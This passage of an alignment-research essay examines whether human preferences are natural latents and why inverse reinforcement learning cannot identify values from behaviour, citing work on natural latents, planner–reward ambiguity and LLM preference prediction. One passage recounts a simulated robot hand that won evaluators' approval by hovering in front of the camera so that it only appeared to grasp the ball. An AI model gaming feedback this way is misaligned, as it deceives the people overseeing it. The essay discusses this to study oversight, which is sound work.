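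Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 of 1,000 die rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another, because their bound on the error grows with the number of observables. We could instead keep the rolls separate and require only that any 999 of them give nearly the same estimate of the die's bias, which they do.

Larger blocks don't remove the error completely. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates how much a second, equally long run of rolls adds to what the first shows about the exact bias. The second run doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimate and so adds ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit, however long the runs are. Two runs of 500 coin flips have about 3.4 bits of mutual information, so half a bit is a noticeable part of it, though the proportion shrinks as the runs grow. We can round the bias to make it easier to recover from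 one run, but if we round too much, one run will still carry information about the other even when we know the rounded bias.

This calculation uses a looser form of redundancy, which requires only that once we know X₁, X₂ gives no further information about Λ. The looser form ignores irrelevant noise. If we attach a random number to the temperature of a gas, nobody can work out the pair from the molecules, but once we know the molecules at one end, those at the other end add almost no information about the pair. Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, used AI models to prove that if a variable approximately satisfies the looser conditions, some function of the observables approximately satisfies the strict ones. The proof, verified by the proof checker Lean, allows the total error to grow by a factor of up to 1,771, which others have since reduced to 96.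 Even with a factor of 96, a total error of 0.01 bits under the looser conditions guarantees only that some variable has an error below 0.96 bits under the strict ones, which is almost the entropy of a fair coin toss.

### Where the guarantee runs out

Alice and Bob need to agree only about X₁ and X₂. They can learn about them from different sources and disagree about everything else. But they must also divide what they observe in the same way. If Bob treated the whole container of gas as a single observable, his latent variable would have no connection between observables to explain, and Alice could conclude nothing about it. The theorem would also not apply if Bob predicted the molecules much better than Alice did, because their probabilities would differ.

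If two agents' predictions agree only approximately, their natural latents may still be very different. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives an example in which X₁ is a random million-bit message sent down a line and X₂ is the output. Alice is almost sure that the line is broken and puts out unrelated random bits, while Bob is almost sure that it copies the message perfectly. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. Alice thinks X₁ and X₂ are almost independent, so a constant is an approximate natural latent for her. For Bob, the message itself is one. Both latents satisfy mediation and redundancy to within about a billionth of a bit, but Bob's contains a million bits and Alice's contains none.

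Alice's and Bob's predictions are only about 50 bits apart by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which the theory uses to measure its errors. Moving either of them to the other's view would take about 50 bits of evidence, which is small beside a million bits but corresponds to odds of about a thousand trillion to one. Alice and Bob expect completely different things to happen almost every time, so it isn't surprising that they have different concepts. The example suggests that KL divergence is a poor test of whether two agents agree, more than it suggests that natural latents are useless when agreement is imperfect. This is still a problem for the theory, because its proofs rely on KL divergence.

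Each agent can partly repair this by building a latent variable through resampling, which means randomly drawing new values of each observable given the others. Alice's and Bob's variables still differ by about a million bits, but what they imply about X₁ and X₂ differs by only about 100 bits on average. A similar result holds for other distributions, but the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows.

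Finally, many pairs of observables have no useful natural latent, even approximately. The coin toss and its unreliable report have 0.53 bits of mutual information. Any variable that satisfies mediation exactly must carry at least 0.87 bits of information about them, while any variable that satisfies redundancy exactly carries none. An exact natural latent exists only when the minimum for mediation equals the maximum for redundancy, and both then equal the mutual information.

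*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives the best tradeoff between mediation error and redundancy error for two jointly Gaussian variables, using the looser form of redundancy. The table shows the smallest possible value of the larger error.

| Correlation | Mutual information (bits) | Smallest possible error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 1.68 | 0.20 |

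As the correlation approaches 1, the mutual information grows without limit, but the smallest possible error never exceeds about 0.21 bits. Strongly correlated variables can therefore have a natural latent that captures most of the information they share. But at a correlation of 0.5, the error is about two-fifths of the mutual information.

A small error therefore means little on its own. Harwood points out in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that two trivial variables are always approximate natural latents. One is a constant, which satisfies redundancy perfectly and has a mediation error equal to the mutual information between the observables. The other is a copy of one observable, which satisfies mediation perfectly and has a redundancy error equal to the uncertainty that remains about that observable once the other is known. If two observables have only 0.05 bits of mutual information, a constant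 is a natural latent to within 0.05 bits, even though it gives Alice no information about Bob.

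## Whether only a mental preference can be a natural latent

One might argue that Ana's preference for tea can be a natural latent, and so something that a machine and a colleague are guaranteed to share, only if it is a preference in the mentalist's sense. A natural latent must be recoverable from each of several separate observables. On this argument, a behaviourist's preference is a summary that someone compiles from Ana's choices afterwards, so it can't be what those choices have in common. If any preference is a natural latent, it must therefore be a state of mind that shows up in what Ana picks, what she pays and what she says.

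If this argument worked, anyone building a value learner would have a mathematical reason to target mental states. It would also fit what some alignment researchers already think. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* separates a person's values from both their stated and revealed preferences. A commenter on *What is the alignment problem* doubts that the field's central concepts will turn out to be behaviourist, meaning "as if" descriptions based on how a system turns inputs into outputs.

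A natural latent must be recoverable from several observables, but Wentworth and Lorell leave open what the observables are. They usually picture two things separated in time or space, and their theorems don't require different kinds of evidence, such as choices, prices and reports. Ana's choices in March and her choices in April can be separate observables, just as two regions of a gas can.

It is also roughly true that a behaviourist's preference summarises choices. Behaviourists like Clarke, who include hypothetical choices, can reply that the recorded choices are only a sample of the pattern, which we infer from them as we infer a coin's bias from its flips. The argument has its best chance against a stricter behaviourist, for whom a preference is just a tally of recorded choices.

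The argument is mistaken because a summary can be something several observables share. For example, the average energy of the molecules at one end of a container of gas is a summary, and the molecules at the other end have almost exactly the same average.

### Two weeks of tea

Suppose half the people in Ana's office rank tea above coffee, and the other half rank coffee above tea. Each person takes the drink they rank higher nine times in ten, and their lapses are independent. Before Ana has chosen anything, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about her ranking, and one cup reduces this to 0.47 bits. Five cups split 5–0 or 4–1 92 per cent of the time, which leaves almost no doubt about her ranking. A 3–2 split leaves odds of only 9 to 1, or 0.47 bits. On average, about 0.04 bits of uncertainty remain after five cups.

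Let X₁ be Ana's five cups in one working week and X₂ her five cups in the next. Her ranking satisfies mediation exactly, because the lapses are independent, and it satisfies redundancy to within 0.04 bits. It is therefore a good natural latent over her choices alone.

A mentalist may answer that this ranking is a state of Ana's mind. We can replace it with a tally, defined as whichever drink she took more often in the first week. The tally is a function of X₁, and we can work it out from X₂ to within about 0.11 bits. Once we know it, the two weeks have only about 0.02 bits of mutual information left. The tally does a little worse than the ranking because about one week in 117 gives a misleading majority, but both errors shrink as the blocks get longer. The tally and the ranking also nearly determine each other. If we know either one, only about 0.07 bits of uncertainty remain about the other.

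It matters that we grouped the cups, as we did with Carol's coin flips. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* explains why three flips of a biased coin have no natural latent. We would have to be able to recover the latent from the first flip alone, so it could be little more than a copy of that flip, and we can't work out one flip from the other two.

Some summaries do behave as the argument claims. Suppose we give people one point for owning a bicycle and one for liking opera, where half of people own a bicycle, half like opera, and the two are independent. If we know only that Ben owns a bicycle, his total is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so the redundancy error is 1 bit. Mediation also fails, because if we know that Ben's total is 1, learning that he owns a bicycle tells us that he doesn't like opera. That is 1 bit of information, but only half of people score 1, so the mediation error is 0.5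 bits.

This total fails because its two parts are unrelated, while Ana's tally succeeds because her choices in one week predict her choices in the next. So some summaries are natural latents and others are not. A behaviourist needs Ana's choices to be consistent enough that one large block of them reveals the pattern in another, and he already wanted that consistency.

### Common variables without common causes

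The two conditions concern only the joint probabilities of the latent variable and the observables, so they don't restrict what the variable is made of. We can see this with the two robots that always make the same choices, one from a stored ranking of drinks and the other from a list. Suppose there are five drinks, and we record each robot's choices from all ten pairs on Monday and again on Tuesday. There are 120 possible rankings, so if they are equally likely, we start with 6.9 bits of uncertainty about the ranking. Either day's record removes all of it, and once we know the ranking, one day's choices don't help us predict the other's. The ranking is therefore an exact natural latent for both robots, although only one of them contains a ranking.

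According to *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, variables that carry exactly the same information are effectively the same latent. Its example is a gas in a piston, where any two of temperature, pressure and density fix the third, so every pair carries the same information. If Ana's state of mind and the pattern in her choices carry the same information, then they are effectively the same latent, and there is no further question about which of them is the natural one.

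A natural latent over choices does not have to be a ranking. Guala's car shopper chooses in a circle. If she does this reliably, we can recover the circle from any large enough block of her choices, and the blocks are independent given the circle. Two observers would be guaranteed to share this pattern, even though no ranking of the cars fits her choices.

A natural latent also needn't cause the observables. In another example from *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, Alice draws random green and purple lines and sends Bob a copy without the purple ones. Bob then adds his own purple lines. The green lines are a natural latent between the two pictures, since both pictures contain them and the purple lines in one are unrelated to those in the other. But Bob's green lines are copies of Alice's, so no hidden third thing produced both sets.

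A constructed preference can be a natural latent if it is constructed once and the result lasts. In the experiments on coherent arbitrariness, the first offer people considered had a lasting effect on what they asked for. If someone remembers her first price and sticks to it, that price will be a natural latent over her later answers, even if she had no price in mind until the experimenter suggested one.

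We also can't tell from the conditions which of two explanations is right. Suppose the tea is always nearer the door. Any week's cups show that Ana usually takes tea, and two observers who predict her choices equally well will share this variable. The variable might reflect her taste or the position of the pots, and the observers would have to move the pots to find out which.

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to test language models on a similar problem. They showed nine models preferences in which a deeper value and a superficial feature went together, then tested which of the two the models had picked up. The models tended to generalise the superficial preference. If a value and a feature always go together, they carry the same information, so either both or neither is a natural latent over those examples, and only examples that separate them can favour one over the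 other.

### When choosing and pricing disagree

So far the observables have been blocks of choices. The argument looks stronger when they come from different elicitation methods. Let X₁ be the drink that someone ranks first when choosing, and X₂ the drink she ranks first when pricing. Suppose that half of the people rank tea first under each method, and that 90 per cent of people rank the same drink first under both. Then X₁ and X₂ are related in the same way as the coin toss and its unreliable report, with 0.53 bits of mutual information. The table gives the errors, in bits, for three candidate latents.

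| Candidate | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| The drink ranked first when choosing | 0 | 0.47 |
| Whether both methods put tea first | 0.007 | 0.23 |
| A constant | 0.53 | 0 |

No variable that we can compute from the two rankings has a smaller worst error than the 0.23 bits in the middle row, which is more than two-fifths of the information the rankings share. Whether both methods put coffee first is an equally good variable. Suppose Alice says that people prefer tea only if both methods put tea first, and Bob says that people prefer coffee only if both methods put coffee first. They will agree on the easy cases but disagree about everyone whose two answers conflict, and these are the people whose preferences are in question. Knowing Bob's label for a person leaves 0.38 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

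If the methods agree for only 60 per cent of people, the rankings share 0.03 bits of information. The best candidate for a natural latent is then a constant, which carries no information about any person's preferences.

For at least one pair of bets, real people look more like this second case. In Loomes and Pogrebna's main experiment, 117 people made standard reversals and one made a non-standard reversal. Another 27 favoured the P-bet in both tasks, and 39 favoured the $-bet in both. The mutual information between the two rankings is about 0.03 bits, out of a maximum of 0.62.

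Disagreement doesn't always prevent a natural latent, though. If everyone ranked tea and coffee one way when choosing and the opposite way when pricing, each ranking would determine the other. The two rankings would share a full bit of information even though they never agreed.

A less extreme version could arise with the road-safety programmes, where the imaginary respondent's rate for trading money against lives rose from 0.3 when matching to 0.8 when choosing. Suppose choosing multiplied everyone's rate by the same 8/3. Procedure invariance would fail badly, since many people would favour one programme when choosing and the other when matching. But anyone who knew the multiplier could convert one rate into the other, so the rate would be a natural latent across the two methods. We couldn't use the theory to work out which rate, if either, reflected the respondent's real preference. For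 bets, a fixed conversion like this looks unlikely, because the values implied by people's choices were so weakly related to the prices they stated.

### What mentalists and constructivists can expect

A preference need not be mental to be a natural latent, but mentalism predicts something that behaviourists have no reason to expect. If Ana's preference is a state that causes her choices, her reports and her disappointment when the tea runs out, we should be able to recover the same variable from any one of them. Once we know that variable, her reports should help us little in predicting her choices. Her preference would then be a natural latent over very different kinds of evidence. A machine that had only seen her choose and a friend who had only heard her talk could each infer the same preference.

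This prediction can fail, and the account of values in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* can fail in a similar way. It treats values as real only to the extent that they compactly describe the brain's reward signals. If they don't, a skeptic who denies that there is anything to estimate "would be entirely correct".

Research on risk-taking provides one test of the prediction. If we treat the scores as jointly Gaussian, the stability of the general factor R over six months corresponds to 0.92 bits of mutual information. Questionnaires and choice tasks share at most about 0.05 bits, even after the rough correction for noise. So there may well be a useful latent variable for what people report over time, but reports and laboratory choices share very little information for one to capture.

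A mental preference can also fail to be a natural latent. Adam may really prefer renting films, but if a compulsion drives his shopping, nobody can recover that preference from his receipts, so it isn't a natural latent over what he says and what he buys. Mediation can fail too. If we ask Ana to choose a drink and rate it on the same bad afternoon, her mood may affect both answers, and her lasting preference won't account for the resulting link between them. Asking on different days would help.

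Constructivists should expect natural latents within a single elicitation method, such as each person's stable way of pricing bets. They can also find one that covers several methods by dividing the evidence differently. Suppose we ask Ana to choose between drinks and to price them in January, and to do both again in July. If she answers each kind of question in a stable way, her answers from either month reveal both her choosing ranking and her pricing ranking, and the pair of rankings is a natural latent between the months. A colleague and a machine could share this pair exactly, but the two rankings might still conflict about which drink she prefers.

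The ingredients of a preference raise the same issue. In the earlier example, choosing weighted people's concern for saving lives four times as heavily as their concern for saving money, and pricing did the reverse. Someone's answers when choosing then have a correlation of 0.97 with her concern for lives, but her answers when pricing have a correlation of only 0.24 with it. Her concern for lives is therefore not a natural latent across the two methods. If each block of evidence includes both methods, though, we can solve for both concerns, because

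choosing = 4 × lives + money, and pricing = lives + 4 × money.

Anyone who knows the two answers and the weights can work out the two concerns, and anyone who knows the concerns can work out the answers. The behaviourist's two patterns and the constructivist's two ingredients are therefore the same natural latent, written in different ways. A mentalist who wants to call the concerns Ana's real attitudes needs another reason, such as evidence that they also explain what she does in situations with neither a choice nor a price.

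### The things people value and the values themselves

A broader version of the question is whether human values are a *natural abstraction*, a concept that a wide range of minds would form from observing the same world. Natural latents are an attempt to make this idea precise. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth made an early case that human values are a natural abstraction. A tree is a complicated product of evolution, but "tree" is still a natural abstraction, because it captures what we can learn about distant trees by observing one tree. Networks trained only to predict often represent trees simply, such as with a single neuron. Wentworth thought humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, and gave a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values.

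Wentworth has since separated two claims that this argument treated as one. He is fairly confident that the *things people value* are natural abstractions. People care about trees, cars and other people, and don't care about quantum fields or a category like "heads and thumbs but no other body parts". He is agnostic about whether human values *themselves* are a natural abstraction.

Tea passes the redundancy test easily because we can recognise it from its smell, its colour, its taste or the leaves in the pot, just as we can recognise dogs by their faces, fur or barking. A machine could therefore share Ana's concept of tea exactly and still be wrong about whether she ranks it above coffee. The machine needs the concept to represent her preference, but it can't infer anything about her ranking from the concept alone.

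The main argument for the stronger claim is that machines have to predict people. *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values* asks for objections to the idea but argues for it. It is hard to imagine a model that predicts the text of the whole internet well without something like our concepts of fairness, betrayal and autonomy, because so much of what people write depends on them. This is a persuasive argument that models will learn the concepts, but not that they will learn people's preferences. A novelist needs a concept of honour to write about duels even if she would never fight one, and a model that understands fairness may still not know how much Ana would give up for it.

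Some sceptics argue that minds develop some concepts for predicting the world and others for getting what they want. Prediction pushes different minds towards the same concepts, but the habits that help one kind of creature pursue its rewards may be a jumble that makes sense only to similar creatures. Soares makes a related point about kindness in *Niceness is unnatural*. Other traits could have served the same purpose for our ancestors, and the form our kindness took depended on details of their circumstances. Wentworth thinks niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural abstractions than human values as a whole, but he isn't very confident, and he accepts that they may be natural only in a world made up mostly of human minds.

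These objections are strong against the idea that an alien civilisation, or an AI trained without human data, would develop our values or even a concept of them. They matter less for a machine that learns from people. Most civilisations would probably have a concept of a sphere, and few would think of the shape of the human body without having met humans. But any civilisation that dealt with humans would soon need a concept of that shape, however accidental the shape is. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* uses laws as a similar example. People choose their laws and could change them, but as long as police, courts and citizens follow the same ones, an outsider who models these people has to represent those laws.

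Two other objections still apply to a machine that learns from people. Values differ a great deal between cultures, which Wentworth gives as the main reason to doubt that they are a natural abstraction. There may also be several reasonable ways to work out what one person values, and several more to combine the values of many people, with nothing in the data to favour one of them. The 10 per cent of people whose choosing and pricing rankings conflict are a small example of this. Wentworth also argues, in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, that people use "goodness" and "human values" differently, so a machine could find one of these concepts and miss the other.

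Even a natural latent over people might not help us learn any one person's preferences. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* points out that we can't learn the general properties of dogs from a single dog, which might have three legs, but we can estimate them from any thousand dogs picked at random. Similarly, two random groups of ten thousand people would give nearly the same picture of what humans tend to value, and that picture could be a natural latent between the groups. It would include the fact that most people dislike pain, but not whether Ana prefers tea.

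This distinction matters when we interpret evidence that language models have learned human preferences. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of life stories to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans. The lives differed in income, length, working conditions and other features, and each participant picked the one they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, and the model valued several features of a life much as people do.

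A model could do this by knowing only what is popular. Suppose each person independently picks the more popular of two lives 70 per cent of the time. Two people then agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always picks the popular life agrees with each of them 70 per cent of the time. It would predict Ana's choice better than her colleague's choice does, without having learned anything that sets her apart from other people.

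## Learning preferences from behaviour

A machine that knows what most people like still has to find out what Ana likes, and the obvious way is to watch her. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the best-known method for this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system starts with a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and learns behaviour that earns a high total reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from behaviour that maximises it.

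In the formal version, Ana is in some state s, such as standing in the kitchen beside a full kettle, and takes an action a. Her action leads to a new state, with probabilities that the learner knows. Her *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state, and the theory assumes that she follows the policy with the highest expected value of

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

R is her reward function, and the discount factor γ < 1 gives later rewards less weight. The learner knows π and has to find R.

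Economists were already working on almost the same problem, which they called dynamic discrete choice. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) show that the two fields started separately and arrived at the same formula for how people choose.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

If Ana got a reward of 1 whatever she did, every policy would be optimal, including the one she follows. So a constant reward function fits any behaviour, as Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but it is a convention, because Ana's behaviour is no evidence that her preferences are as strong as they could be.

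The usual repair is to assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. If u(a) is the value of option a to Ana, the probability that she picks it is

P(a) = exp(βu(a)) / [exp(βu(a₁)) + exp(βu(a₂)) + …],

where the sum covers everything on offer. When β is zero she picks at random, and when it is large she nearly always picks the best option. Engineers call people who choose this way *Boltzmann-rational*. Economists usually interpret the randomness differently. They assume that Ana always picks what is best for her at that moment, and that the choice looks random only because they can't see everything that affects it.

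Suppose Ana chooses tea over coffee nine times in ten. The formula then gives β(u(tea) − u(coffee)) = ln 9, or about 2.2. The constant reward predicts tea only half the time, so her choices are now evidence against it. The learner can also infer how strong her preferences are, because she makes more exceptions when two drinks are close in value. But it learns only the product of β and the difference in value, so it can't tell whether Ana cares a lot about drinks and chooses carelessly or cares a little and chooses carefully.

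Another ambiguity remains when actions have later consequences. Each afternoon, Ana goes either downstairs or upstairs for her break, and she goes down nine times in ten. Perhaps the walk down is worth 2.2 more to her than the walk up (with β at 1), or perhaps she doesn't care about the walk but prefers the tea downstairs. If γ is 0.9 and the tea comes one step later, the tea downstairs has to be worth about 2.4 (2.2/0.9) more to her than the tea upstairs. Both reward functions predict the same behaviour.

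Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, quantify this kind of ambiguity. With n states and k actions in each, the reward function consists of nk numbers. The probabilities of the actions in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers. We can therefore choose n numbers freely, one for each state, and still find a reward function that fits the policy.

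We can resolve the ambiguity by changing Ana's surroundings. If the office swaps the two teas, Ana will still go down nine times in ten if she likes the walk, but she will go up nine times in ten if she likes the better tea. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same person in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines her rewards up to a constant, which doesn't affect her choices. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) similarly shows that, for people who always choose optimally, two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every task only if they differ by a constant.

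A behaviourist can accept everything so far. R can be a summary of what Ana would do in various circumstances, and Clarke would expect us to learn more about R by watching her in new ones. But all these results assume that we already know the rule that leads from Ana's rewards to her choices.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when we don't know the rule that leads from a person's preferences to their behaviour. They call this rule a *planner*, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The planner contains all of a person's rationality, biases and bad habits. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with someone's policy π if p(R) = π. From behaviour, we can learn only that the person's real pair is one of the compatible ones.

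Clarke's Adam buys kitchenware compulsively but would much rather rent films. Suppose he orders a film when he chooses a week ahead, but buys a saucepan when he is standing in a shop that offers both. The table gives four pairs compatible with these choices. The last column shows what a machine would choose for him if it believed the pair and maximised the reward.

| Planner | Reward | What the machine would choose |
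|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 for a film ahead of time, 1 for a saucepan in the shop, 0 otherwise | A film ahead of time, a saucepan in the shop |
| Inverted: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 for a film ahead of time, −1 for a saucepan in the shop, 0 otherwise | A saucepan ahead of time, a film in the shop |
| Indifferent: does what Adam does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |
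| Impulsive: gives too much weight to what he can have at once | 10 for a film, 6 for a saucepan | A film both times |

After talking to Adam, we would probably pick the impulsive planner. But observing more of his behaviour can't help the machine find it, because the rational, inverted and indifferent pairs can be built to fit any policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what Adam would do in every state, and the pairs still fit equally well. We could learn what Ana liked by swapping the teas because we had assumed that she was Boltzmann-rational in both arrangements.

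The tie matters because a machine may act on the reward. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about this result, compares it with two versions of general relativity that make identical predictions, so a physicist could use either. The four pairs also make identical predictions about Adam, but a machine that served him would do very different things depending on which pair it used.

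### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right pair

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. They show that the wrong pairs are about as simple as the simplest compatible pair.

Suppose the shortest program that describes Adam's policy is a million bits long. We can get his policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward, and the instruction to do that might take 100 bits. So no compatible pair can be more than 100 bits shorter than the policy, because otherwise the pair plus that instruction would be a shorter program for the policy. We can also turn the policy into the indifferent pair by adding the short instruction "do this whatever the reward". For the rational pair, we add only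 "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else", and for the inverted pair we add a couple of minus signs as well. All three are therefore within a few hundred bits of the shortest compatible pair.

Favouring simple explanations may well lead us to a ranking of drinks for Ana, but it doesn't justify calling that ranking what she wants. One ranking can summarise her choices from thousands of menus, so it is probably part of the simplest explanation of her behaviour. But the shortest description of her policy will then use the ranking too, and the indifferent planner can contain it as a step in the calculation while her reward is zero everywhere.

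Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the pair we would endorse is longer than the minimum because it has to specify how strong each of Adam's biases is. In their example, the experiment with social security numbers, we would need to know how much the digits changed each person's price for each product, and why the effect was larger for chocolates than for wine. Much of this information is already in the policy. But we also have to decide what counts as a bias, and people disagree about that, both between and within cultures. If these decisions took 50 extra bits, a learner that halves the odds of a theory for each extra bit would start with odds of about a thousand trillion to one against the right pair.

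They call this part of the argument a conjecture, and it depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right pair had a very short name. The problem with signs is harder to avoid. Reversing both the planner and the reward of any compatible pair gives another compatible pair of almost the same length. For the impulsive Adam, the reversed pair has a planner that makes him act impulsively against his own interests, with rewards of −10 for films and −6 for saucepans. Even if simplicity favoured the impulsive pair over the first three in the table, it would hardly favour that pair over the reversed one.

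People still manage to understand each other, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they go wrong. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few simple ones will be enough. I think this reading is right. The result shows that no amount of behavioural data would reveal someone's values without further assumptions. But very weak assumptions rule out the inverted and indifferent pairs, since hardly anyone doubts that people generally try to get what they want. It is harder to tell whether Adam's mistake was his order from a week ago or his purchase in the shop.

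### Assuming a particular bias

One reply is to build known biases into the planner. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people discount the future at a constant rate, but experiments suggest that they discount steeply over short delays and gently over long ones. A common formula divides the value of something d days away by 1 + d. In one example, a film is worth 10 to Adam and a saucepan is worth 6, but the film comes a day later. A week before he could have the saucepan, it scores 6/8 = 0.75 and the film scores 10/9 ≈ 1.1, so he orders the film. In the shop, where he can have the saucepan immediately, it scores 6 and the film scores 10/2 = 5, so he buys the saucepan. A learner that uses this formula can fit both choices with one set of rewards and infer that Adam likes films more.

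The formula is compatible with the view that 10 and 6 are what Adam really wants and the discounting is his mistake, and also with the view that he knows what he wants only when it is in front of him. A behaviourist can use the formula to predict his purchases, but calling one of them a mistake goes beyond any pattern in what he does.

Also, the assumed rule will always be somewhat wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates several kinds of error, while the assumption of perfect optimality tolerates none. But none of the standard models is guaranteed to give a good answer if the learner assumes a discount factor that is even slightly wrong.

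Suppose Ana's discount factor, γ, is 0.99 and her rewards include a gain of 1,000 today followed by a loss of 1,010.1 tomorrow. These cancel out for her (0.99 × 1,010.1 = 1,000), so she behaves as if neither existed, and nobody could tell from her behaviour whether they did. If a machine uses 0.98 instead, the loss is worth only 989.9 today, and the machine calculates a net gain of about 10, which would outweigh a real preference worth 1.

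Few people can have rewards like these, and Skalse and Abate are describing worst cases. Their other result, that arbitrarily small errors about someone's policy can lead to large errors about her rewards, depends on her being almost indifferent to everything, which they also consider unlikely. They cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of people's irrationality led to large errors, but a less wrong model led to smaller ones. So partial knowledge of human biases seems worth having, though there is no guarantee that it is enough.

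### Assuming a belief or a way of learning

People also choose badly because they are mistaken about the facts, which is an old objection to defining preference by choice. In one early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The hand sometimes won approval by hovering between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating the approval as a response to what the evaluator believed had happened. If we know she thought the hand was holding the ball, we can infer from her approval that she wants the ball grasped, even if the hand was only hovering.

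Lang and Forré's model calculates an evaluator's feedback by multiplying the degree to which she believes each feature is present by how much she likes that feature, then adding the results. Suppose the features are "holds the ball" and "lifts the ball", and she scores a video 5 when she believes that both happened. That score alone doesn't show how much she likes each feature. If she also gives 2 to a video in which she believes the ball was held but not lifted, then holding is worth 2 and lifting 3. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs across all the videos cover the possible combinations of features.

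But someone has to supply her features and beliefs. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can do this exactly, and suggest adapting large AI models as a substitute, though they haven't yet tried it. Behaviour alone can't supply the beliefs either, because *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that an agent's actions only partly determine its model of the world. This reply is no longer behaviourist, unless it counts as the limited kind of mentalism that Thoma allows for describing options.

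Someone may also be finding out what she likes while the machine watches, as when she samples several genres of film before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers two kinds of learner. If we know only that her average shortfall from the best option shrinks to zero, we can work out which option she likes best but can't be sure of learning how she values the others. If she is Boltzmann-rational and her estimates of the rewards converge quickly enough, we can recover all the rewards, up to a constant, from how often she picks each option. Both results assume that she has fixed rewards to discover, which a strong constructivist would deny.

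### Asking for more than choices

If observing a user isn't enough to learn her preferences, a machine could intervene. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who learns from her experiences but misperceives some of them. Suppose Ana tries two tea stalls, which serve good tea 40 and 20 per cent of the time, and she mistakes half of the bad cups for good ones. The tea seems good to her 70 per cent of the time at the first stall (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) and 60 per cent at the second (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8). She will behave like an unbiased person choosing between stalls that serve good tea 70 and 60 per cent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only which stall she visits can do no better than guess whether she is the biased person or the unbiased one.

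Biechy and colleagues have a test for a different bias, in which someone discounts bad news more heavily the surer they are of their opinion. The machine arranges a run of bad cups at Ana's favourite stall. An unbiased person soon goes elsewhere, while a biased one keeps coming back. The test uses only choices as evidence, so it fits the epistemological thesis of revealed preference. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because it holds even if the machine knows how Adam would respond to every intervention. The test works because Biechy and colleagues assume that Ana is one of two kinds of person, and that both kinds learn and choose by the same known rule.

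Designers can also specify in advance which values people might be acting on. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start from a list of the values that matter in a particular setting. Their system learns what each value means in that setting and how much weight each person gives it. They tested it on simulated firefighters and on simulated travellers in a road network based on Shanghai's, where the values were correlated and so harder to separate. The designers assume both the list of values and that people add the values up.

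### Showing compared with stating

The most obvious further evidence is what people say they want. Ellis and Huang (2026) compared such statements with choices in *Should I State or Should I Show?* In their experiment, American adults recruited online chose between two lotteries 13 times. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between lotteries on their behalf, with their earlier choices on screen. Finally, they made 13 new choices between similar lotteries. Bonuses depended on the participants' own choices or their agents' choices, so people had a reason to take both tasks seriously.

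Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each person's first 13 choices and another copy the person's instructions. They then counted how many of the new choices each copy predicted. After they excluded people whose instructions were uninformative or contained pasted text, 267 remained.

| What the AI had to go on | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
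| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that the AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

A gap of three percentage points is less than half a question out of 13, though it is too consistent to be chance. It looks larger beside the 65 per cent the AI scored with no information, since the instructions added six points to that and the choices added nine. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder questions or from questions designed to reveal departures from standard theory, but not if they came from easy questions, where nearly everyone agreed. Ellis and Huang got similar results with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

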